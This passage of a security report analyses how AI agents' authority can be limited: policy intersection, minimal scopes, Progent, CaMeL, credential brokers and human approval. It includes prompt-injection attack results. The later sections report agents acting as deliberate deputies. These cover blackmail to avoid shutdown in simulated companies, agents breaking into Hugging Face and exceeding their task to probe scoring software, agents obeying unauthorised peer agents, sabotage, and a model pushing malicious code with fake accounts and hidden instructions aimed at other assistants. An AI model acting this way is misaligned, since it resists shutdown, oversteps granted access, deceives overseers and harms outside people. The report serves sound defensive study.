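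A useful study would sample agents in several organizations, build a graph for each, and test the paths to the most sensitive resources. It could then report the share of each agent's effective authority that is missing from its explicit grants. In the earlier worked example, that share was four of seven items, or 57%, but this figure results from how the example was set up and is not evidence about real firms.

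## Limiting how far an agent's authority reaches

Once a firm knows what an agent can reach, it can start to reduce that access. Tokens that grant less access at each handoff, ScopeGate's lists of approved values, and permissions that expire after each step can enforce a limit, but someone first has to decide what the limit should be. Designers have based that decision on the user's rights, the needs of the task, the origin of the data, or a person's judgment. Some also keep the agent's credentials where the agent can't access them.

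### Requiring permission from both the user and the agent

Under policy intersection, an action goes ahead only if the rules for the user and the rules for the agent both allow it:

allowed actions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do

Inckot's *Who's Driving?* describes a gateway that the company Runlayer is building around this rule. Every tool call passes through the gateway, which checks the agent's policies and then the user's. It also checks that the user still delegates to the agent, so a revocation takes effect at the next call.

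Suppose the firm's assistant may read invoices, pay suppliers and read the payroll file:

| Situation | User's rules | Agent's rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intern asks for everyone's salary | Deny | Allow | Refused |
| A manager asks the assistant to delete the ledger | Allow | Deny | Refused |
| An accountant asks it to pay an invoice | Allow | Allow | Paid |
| While it works for the accountant, it follows a stranger's email and pays him | Allow | Allow | Paid |

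The first row is the case that intersection handles best. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five partner agencies, gives a similar example. An insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. An intersection rule would block the deletion.

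The last row shows where the rule fails. Inckot calls policy intersection a "kill switch" for confused deputies, which is too strong. In one of his examples, a user asks an agent to summarize her email, and the agent then uses the same token to send email. If she and the agent are both allowed to send email, policy intersection allows the agent to send it.

The rule also needs a user, and some tasks have none. Suppose the assistant runs every night to match bank payments with invoices. If the gateway treats the missing user as someone with no permissions, the job cannot run. If it skips the user check, only the agent's own rules remain, which is how Inckot handles agents that run unattended. A stranger whose invoice the job reads could then misuse any of the agent's permissions. The firm could run the job under the name of the employee who scheduled it, but the job would gain permissions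 when she was promoted and might stop when she left. A separate agent that can only read bank statements and report mismatches would be safer.

Intersection requires accurate rules for every user, including what they may have a service do for them. The operator's rules also matter because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a user may request something the operator prohibits, and an operator may offer tools that a particular user is not allowed to use.

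### Choosing the smallest set of permissions for a task

The accountant is allowed to pay suppliers, but the assistant does not need that permission to summarize invoices. Several systems therefore try to work out the smallest set of permissions required for each task.

MiniScope does this with OAuth scopes. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it first orders scopes by containment, so that one scope ranks below another if the other permits everything it does. It then chooses among the remaining options with an integer program, a calculation that finds the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices. In general form, such a program is:

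minimize c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the agent receives scope i and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the penalty assigned to that scope. The chosen scopes must together permit every call the task needs.

There may be more than one smallest set of permissions. Suppose the assistant has to read one invoice, and the file store accepts either of two scopes. One permits reading and changing all invoices, and the other permits reading every file, including payroll. Neither scope contains the other, so the choice depends on whether the designer considers it worse for the assistant to be able to change invoices or to read payroll.

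Real services offer such choices. Google publishes the scopes that each method accepts for 517 of its APIs. When a method accepts several, any one is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether their optimum is unique. ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents choose tools with more access than they need, excludes cases where the difference in privilege is ambiguous, so its scores do not cover these choices.

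*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that scopes are inherently too broad. A scope covers a type of action, such as sending a payment, but a user's task implies a specific payment, with a particular payee and amount. The paper's system, PAuth, authorizes only the specific operations the task implies. In five test suites, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call.

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also works with individual calls and their arguments. A language model writes a policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software checks every call against the policy. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says:

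1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the Slack account and post there. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the account name is `alice`. The model proposes restricting posts to that account. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
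4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the agent tries to do so, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it.
5. The agent posts the summary to `alice`, as the policy allows.

The stranger's message could also mislead the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P, using a solver, a program that can determine whether logical conditions are compatible. It applies a change automatically only if

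A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A is the set of calls that a policy allows. A change that removed one recipient and added another would fail this test and need approval, even though the number of recipients stayed the same.

The researchers tested Progent on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and ASB. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Test | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
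| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In most of the successful attacks on ASB, the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of tools the task needed. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks too.

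The tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee did not limit the agent in these runs. The low attack success rates depended on the policy model, which seldom added what the attacker wanted. An attacker who focused on misleading that model might succeed more often. Fewer attacks succeeded when Progent refused every expansion, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

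*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because hostile text in a tool's output may lead to looser limits. The second problem remains wherever a firm approves looser limits automatically. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an injection that merely makes the agent's summary false.

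A list of allowed calls also does not record which instructions the user asked the agent to follow. In the example of Alice's email, the instructions to post on Slack and to forward the inbox both reached the agent by email. The first is legitimate only because the user asked the agent to follow the message that contained it.

### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow defences do record it. They label each piece of data with its source, and use the labels to decide whether the data may influence a privileged action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a well-known example. Suppose an employee asks it to pay the invoice that arrived from a certain supplier:

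1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but no email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and calls the payment tool.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program reaches the invoice, a second model reads it and returns the account number and amount. This model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the invoice cannot make it pay anyone.
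4. The interpreter labels both values as coming from that email. Anything the program computes from them inherits the label.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might require the account number to come from the employee or the supplier ledger. An account number from the email would fail, and the system could refuse or ask the employee.

The text of an email therefore cannot add a step to the program, and the policy can prevent it from choosing the payee. This applies the labels that Rajani and colleagues proposed. Because the planning model never reads the email, the system does not have to treat everything the assistant does after reading one as untrusted.

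Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an unprotected agent completed. The models they tested are now old, so the drop may be larger or smaller with newer ones.

A single average also doesn't show which tasks do worse. CaMeL works best when the request determines the steps. If the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email says, the planning model can't write the steps until the email has been read. Progent can handle such a task by expanding its policy, but this requires trusting whoever approves the expansion.

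The guarantee also depends on the policy. If the firm allows account numbers from invoices because new suppliers have no other way to provide them, a false invoice can still lead to a payment. A stricter policy would have the same drawback as ScopeGate's list of payees.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent's hands

A credential broker is a program that holds an agent's credentials. The agent proposes a call without a credential. The broker checks the call, attaches the right credential, sends the request to the service and returns the result to the agent without the credential.

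Project Navi LLC proposed a version of this for coding agents in a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The proposal treats the agent as untrusted and puts the agent, the broker, and the program that carries out privileged actions in separate containers. Inckot's gateway has a related feature, the session grant, with which a user lets one agent use her existing login at one service.

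A broker blocks a common way of stealing credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, documents and logs. If a token never enters the agent's context or files, an injection cannot make the agent reveal it, and an intruder who copies the agent's logs will not find it there.

But a stranger can still obtain a payment without the token by getting the assistant to request one, because the broker will attach a valid credential to the request. The broker is then another deputy, and to stop misuse it has to apply one of the other methods before it attaches a credential. It also has to send each credential only to a fixed address, or it will repeat the flaw in Grafana's server, which let callers choose where its token went.

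A broker has other weak points. It holds the credentials for many agents, so an intruder who takes it over gains what the Salesloft intruders gained from Drift. If a session grant covers a whole organization, everyone again shares one person's access. A broker also does nothing about keys left in a support case or on an employee's computer. NIST warns that an agent may find such forgotten credentials and use them while pursuing its goal.

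The case for brokers is mostly an argument from design. Neither proposal comes with a measurement of how many thefts a broker prevents.

### Asking a person to approve

A person approving an action can use knowledge that no policy contains. The accountant may know that the firm never ordered the goods on an invoice, even when the supplier is on the ledger and the amount is within the limit. Approval also works for tasks that nobody anticipated.

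The weakness of requiring user approval is that people stop paying attention. NIST compares the problem to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker who has someone's password sends repeated login prompts until the victim approves one. An agent that constantly asks for permission can train its user to click "allow" without reading. NIST's post includes no measurements for agents, so it supports the mechanism but not any particular failure rate. Salomon and colleagues' case, in which developers had turned off approvals, is also consistent with this mechanism.

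Asking users for approval less often should help. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when the reviewer approved everything and never when the reviewer read carefully. The difference is small because the narrow policy had already stopped most attacks, so approval seems most useful as a second defence.

Having the user approve a plan before the agent starts also reduces the number of approval prompts. NIST mentions such "flight plans" as a promising practice. A plan is easier to review than 30 separate calls, but like CaMeL's program, it can't settle in advance the steps that depend on what the agent finds later.

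Prompts shown to the user can also do harm. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user for more information through the agent's application, and a dishonest server could use it to request a password. The protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a tired user may answer anyway. An approval screen can mislead the user too, so it should show the payee and amount from the actual call, not the agent's description of them.

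### Comparing the methods

| Method | What someone must know in advance | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Policy intersection | What each user and each agent may do | Users getting an agent to do what they may not |
| Smallest permission set | Which calls the task needs | Calls that have nothing to do with the task |
| Information-flow tracking | The steps of the task, and which sources may supply each argument | Untrusted text choosing the action or its target |
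| Credential broker | Which credential belongs to which user and service | Theft of credentials from the agent |
| Human approval | Which actions need a person's attention | Actions that the person recognizes as wrong |

A firm can combine these methods. For the invoice assistant, the most valuable pair is probably policy intersection, which covers dishonest users, and a rule about where payees may come from, which covers strangers. The firm can then require approval only for new suppliers and unusually large payments. All of the methods have to check each call as it happens. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a support agent that relied on permission checks made at startup. After an intruder took over one of its components, the agent could still use account-management functions that should have required a new check.

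### When nobody can predict what an agent needs

Four of the five methods require someone to know something about the task or its users, but many people want agents for work they cannot specify in advance. An agent that investigates a fault may need logs from one system, a configuration file from another and a database nobody expected it to need. A narrow policy would block the agent at each step, while a broad one would provide little protection.

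*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey by a different group from Progent's, argues mathematically that static permissions cannot govern agents. Its argument is that no program can verify in advance, for every agent, whether the agent will ever attempt an action outside a fixed set of permissions. An agent could simulate an arbitrary computer program and delete a protected directory if that program ever stops. A perfect verifier would therefore have to determine whether any given program stops, the same impossible problem that a general safety checker would face in Harrison and colleagues' proof.

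The proof correctly shows that nobody can always predict what an agent will attempt, but the conclusion goes too far because a check on each call does not have to predict anything. If the policy forbids deleting the directory, the check refuses the call whenever the agent makes it. The argument is stronger for harmful uses of permitted actions. An agent with permission to read email can use it to find meeting notes or password-reset links, and a fixed permission allows both.

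They propose comparing trust with risk at the time of each action:

safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its intention) ÷ risk of the action

The system would act at once if the margin was high, ask a person if it was moderate, and refuse if it was low. Suppose both trust values are 0.9 and the risk is 0.5. The margin is then 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.62. If the agent reads a stranger's email and trust in its information falls to 0.3, the margin falls to 0.54. That is below 1, so risk outweighs trust. The idea is reasonable, but these numbers are invented, and a firm would need a dependable way to estimate real ones. This would be difficult for a persuasive false invoice, which is dangerous because it gives no apparent reason to lower trust.

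Even an agent with unpredictable needs does not need all its permissions at once. It can start with a few and request more as the work requires. Progent's results support this, since its agents kept completing tasks even though most policy changes only removed permissions. A firm can also freely grant access that does little harm. In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools and used the task's policy to control the rest. Always allowing those tools is safe only if the agent cannot easily send what it reads to an outsider.

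Requests for more access need two kinds of review: one of the call itself, and one of any new resource or agent that the call returns. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* proposes a separate decision on whether to admit the returned resource or agent before anything uses it.

The objection still has some force for open-ended work on live systems, where even a well-informed reviewer may not know whether the next step is necessary. For such work, the firm can give the agent a copy of the data or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes do little damage. A person can then apply the result. This takes more time, and some faults appear only in the live system.

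### What official bodies recommended in 2026

Official advice in 2026 was clearer about giving agents identities than about deciding what they may do. NIST's work began in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It consists largely of questions, including how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict. It proposes a project to show how existing standards, such as OAuth, could apply to agents inside organizations, and lists tracking the sources of prompts and data as one area to explore. Its initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

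The guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners is much firmer. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released it on May 1 with the Australian centre, the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether it would be less risky to use a simpler solution or drop the task.

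By that standard, the invoice assistant should not be making payments. Many organizations already let agents do more than the standard allows, and according to the opening of the same guidance, agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defence. The guidance's limit on tasks is sensible where a firm cannot check individual calls, but it gives little help to a firm that has decided to accept more risk.

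NIST's August post drew on the public comments. It recommends that organizations:

- give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it
- replace shared and long-lived credentials with short-lived tokens for a particular service
- limit permissions tightly, and pass on less authority at each delegation
- isolate agents that run on a user's own computer
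- avoid relying too heavily on human approval

A separate identity for each agent makes policy intersection possible, because a service that receives only the user's name cannot apply the agent's rules as well. But a correctly identified agent can still follow a stranger's instructions.

NIST's (2026) final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, issued on September 15, address theft. Booth et al. (2026) continued the series of posts on October 27 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The NCCoE project is meant to end in a practice guide with worked implementations, but in mid-November its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), still listed it as soliciting comments.

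## Agents that misuse their authority on purpose

A deliberate deputy is an agent that knowingly uses its authority against the wishes of those it serves. Unlike a confused deputy, it does not need anyone to mislead it, so keeping text from untrusted sources away from it would not prevent the misuse.

When an agent oversteps, there are three main explanations:

- **Misunderstanding:** the agent is wrong about the facts or about what it may do.
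- **Over-persistence:** the agent crosses a limit in order to finish its assigned task.
- **Intent:** the agent pursues an aim that conflicts with those of the people it serves.

An agent that pursues its task too persistently also misuses its authority on purpose if it knew it was crossing a limit. Investigators look for evidence that it knew in its actions and written reasoning, although that reasoning may omit some of what led to a decision.

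### What Hardy's repair assumes

Hardy's repair, a separate reference for each file, helps a program that would use the right authority if it could specify which one. A dishonest compiler could still write debugging text to the statistics file, because it needs a reference to that file for its ordinary work. With the earlier "switch hats" call, it could keep the more powerful authority selected.

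Object capabilities still limit the damage a deputy can do deliberately. A dishonest compiler could not overwrite the billing file unless it had a reference to that file or to a program that would write to it on the compiler's behalf. But capabilities no longer ensure that the deputy uses each resource for the right purpose.

The same distinction applies to Miller's bounds on authority. A firm that doubts its assistant's honesty should assume that the assistant might do anything its permissions allow. But the firm can still rely on what it knows about the tools' code, for example that a payment tool pays only suppliers on the ledger. The assistant could choose the most harmful payments that the tool permits and spread them over several weeks. A stranger who plants a sentence in an email usually knows much less about the firm's tools than the assistant does.

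### Directing other deputies

An agent that misuses its authority on purpose can also make the improper request itself. Its tools and subagents are designed to take instructions from it, so it doesn't have to hide an instruction in a document.

The lead agents in the MasDrift experiments often dropped the user's limits by accident, and a dishonest lead agent could do so on purpose. In both cases, an honest subagent would receive the same incomplete request and send the payment service a valid call. Signed delegation records could help an investigator trace the request back to the lead agent, but they would not show why it left out the limits.

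### Limits that do not need the agent's cooperation

Most of the limits described so far have one part that software or a person enforces from outside, and another that depends on the agent:

| Limit | What holds whatever the agent intends | What depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and training | Nothing | Whether it behaves as intended |
| Scopes, audiences and cloud roles | Services refuse calls outside them | How it uses the calls they permit |
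| Tokens that narrow at each handoff | Services can refuse a token broader than its parent | How much authority it passes on within that limit |
| Per-call checks and policy intersection | Forbidden calls fail | Which permitted calls it makes |
| Information-flow tracking | Arguments must come from permitted sources | Whether the planning model writes an honest plan |
| Credential broker | The agent never receives the credential | What it asks the broker to do |
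| Human approval | The action waits for a person | Whether its explanation is honest |
| Ordinary stop commands | Often nothing | Whether it stops |
| Revocation and fences | Services refuse further calls | What it did beforehand |

Information-flow tracking loses more of its value here than the table may suggest. CaMeL prevents outsiders from changing the planning model's program, but it does not protect against the planning model itself. If that model added a payment, the rule on payees would still apply, but the labels would not show that the employee never asked for it. Progent has a similar weakness when a model writes the first policy, because a dishonest model could make that policy too broad.

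Checks that use a policy written by people do better. Mellafe Zuvic points out that such a check works the same way whatever caused the model to make a call. His example is a backdoor, which is hidden training that makes a model take an attacker's chosen action when it sees a trigger phrase. Finding backdoors remains an open research problem, but ScopeGate would refuse a payment to an unlisted account whether a backdoor or an injected email caused it. By the same reasoning, it would refuse the payment if the agent attempted it on purpose. The agent could still use a false summary to persuade the employee to make the payment herself.

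A firm should also keep the policies, approvals and monitoring that constrain an agent outside that agent's effective authority, so that the agent cannot change them.

### Whether wide reach can replace hacking skill

Human intruders often expand their access by using credentials they find rather than by exploiting more software flaws. An agent may have such access from the start, so a model that does badly on tests of hacking ability could still be dangerous in a job with wide permissions.

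The permissions an agent can reach are usually scattered across many services. The agent has to discover them and work out how to combine them, and any service may refuse its calls. Those calls also leave records, and each service's owner can revoke the agent's access. A long plan is therefore harder to complete than a graph of permissions might suggest.

Each obstacle has limits. Scattered permissions offer less protection against many agents that search at once and share what they find. A log helps prevent harm only if someone reads it in time, and even then a permitted call may look ordinary. Revoking an agent's access does not recover files it has already copied. How well the obstacles work depends on the agent and on how quickly people respond, so actual cases are a better guide than the general argument.

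### Anthropic's simulated companies

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. The models had harmless business goals and access to company information, and they could send email without approval. The researchers then created a conflict, such as a plan to replace the model or a change in the company's goals.

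In the best-known scenario, an agent learned from the company's email that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

The company had granted the agent all the access it needed for the blackmail, which required only reading messages and sending one. The agent did not have to steal a credential or mislead another program. Of the cases here, this one most clearly supports the argument that broad access can replace hacking skill.

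It also provides the best evidence of intent. Models often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then explained how it would help them. Instructions not to do such things lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate to 37%, which is still far too high for a firm to depend on those instructions.

However, the researchers designed the scenarios to leave the model few acceptable ways to achieve its goal, and placed the damaging information where the model would find it. The rates therefore do not estimate how often agents blackmail people in ordinary work. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive more often when it concluded that the situation was real (55.1% of those runs) than when it concluded that it was a test (6.5% of those runs).

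Later tests with different scenarios found less misconduct. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the user knows the work has not been done.

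In further tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 began sabotage spontaneously. However, Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at about twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6. The institute cautions that it tested few scenarios and that the models may have behaved better because they recognized they were being tested. The results suggest that spontaneous sabotage is uncommon in the settings tested, but the tests did not repeat the 2025 conflict between an agent and its employer.

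### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. Each agent had to attack a particular target through one specified flaw, but some tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

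The agents used authority of all three kinds:

- **Granted:** they could attack the assigned target and install software packages from an internal repository.
- **Reached through others:** the repository did not keep its users apart, so the agents used it as a message board. It also gave them a route to the internet.
- **Taken:** they used a compromised machine that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and Hugging Face credentials that they found exposed online. They then exploited Hugging Face's servers to obtain more credentials and private records.

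About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found strong evidence that agents often recognized they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. METR found no agent that concluded the break-in was part of its assignment.

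The agents did misunderstand how OpenAI would score them. They had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that software. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring software, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several reasons for joining. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons and did not check the results in detail. The same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was studying.

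Even so, the record supports over-persistence better than misunderstanding. The agents knew about the limit and crossed it hoping for a better score, which makes many of them deliberate deputies. The record does not show that they wanted to harm OpenAI or Hugging Face for its own sake. Some respected other limits. When one agent asked whether it should email a dataset's owner from an account it had found, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

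Agents on the message board also readily followed instructions from others that had no authority over them. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, which may explain this. The agents also had trouble telling who had sent a message. One accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it had not intended. Some agents later began signing their messages, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

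The case only partly supports the idea that reach can replace skill. The exposed credentials opened some accounts, but the agents needed software flaws to get much further. A few agents found those flaws and hundreds then used them, so an agent on the board did not need to find one itself. This sharing also made it matter less that useful permissions were scattered.

Revoking the agents' access worked, but agents had already copied private records. Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, two days after the agents entered its servers, and some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. OpenAI had replaced the shared repository on July 6 after earlier misuse and resumed testing the next day. By July 8, the agents had set up new message boards.

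### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and the prime minister called its direct effects minor.

A breach implies that the agent took access the portal's owner had not granted. These facts do not establish what permissions the agent started with, whether it used another program's authority, or why it entered the portal. The case is therefore not evidence for intent, over-persistence or misunderstanding. It exposes a weakness in the reply about revocation, because a government cannot cancel access it does not know about.

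### The attack on a software project during a British test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July 2026. The agents were supposed to find protected data in a simulated network, but in 10 runs they instead acted against real people or organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The other was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

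In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to get other people's AI coding assistants to follow hidden instructions.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone. The agents did not break out of their test environment. Mythos 5 lacked permission to add code to the project, so it tried to use the maintainer's permission. If a coding assistant had followed the hidden instructions, it would have been a confused deputy, with Mythos 5 in the attacker's position. The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused it. But later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

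Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 misunderstood its situation. It described the people it targeted as simulated, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But it also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the run with simulated tools. The researchers took the model's summary of its earlier work from just before it submitted the code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the attack.

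After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 could therefore reach the right conclusion when asked, so a lack of information does not explain its behavior. But it may not have reached that conclusion while it was working. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, wrongly concluding that its approach was acceptable instead of weighing the evidence. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although human programmers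 who use such assistants keep these files too.

This pattern fits over-persistence better than an innocent mistake or a wish to harm the maintainer. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty. This is compatible with over-persistence, since an agent can deceive someone just to finish a task.

In the replay, a direct prohibition stopped 22 of 25 attacks that factual information alone had not stopped, so it is well worth including. It might have worked better in the user's own prompt than in a summary. But the agent still disregarded the prohibition in 12% of runs, so it also needs a limit imposed from outside.

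Other models besides Mythos 5 had this problem. In the replay, six of the seven models frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in just three models.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these runs, but the reason is uncertain. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they more often recognize a test. If they are only recognizing tests, the better behavior may not carry over to real work.

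Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which the evidence for misunderstanding is stronger. In each, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during a hacking test. The operators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5, by contrast, concluded on its own that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but it does not give a useful rate, because many of the agents in those transcripts would have had no opportunity to reach an outside system.

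The British incident is also relevant to the reply that agents leave records. The unauthorized activity began on July 25, but UK AISI did not detect it until July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute used the records to reconstruct what had happened. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior.

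UK AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run and to require a reason before granting internet access. Its later post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In this case, the institute's controls had left the decision to a volunteer reviewing a stranger's code.
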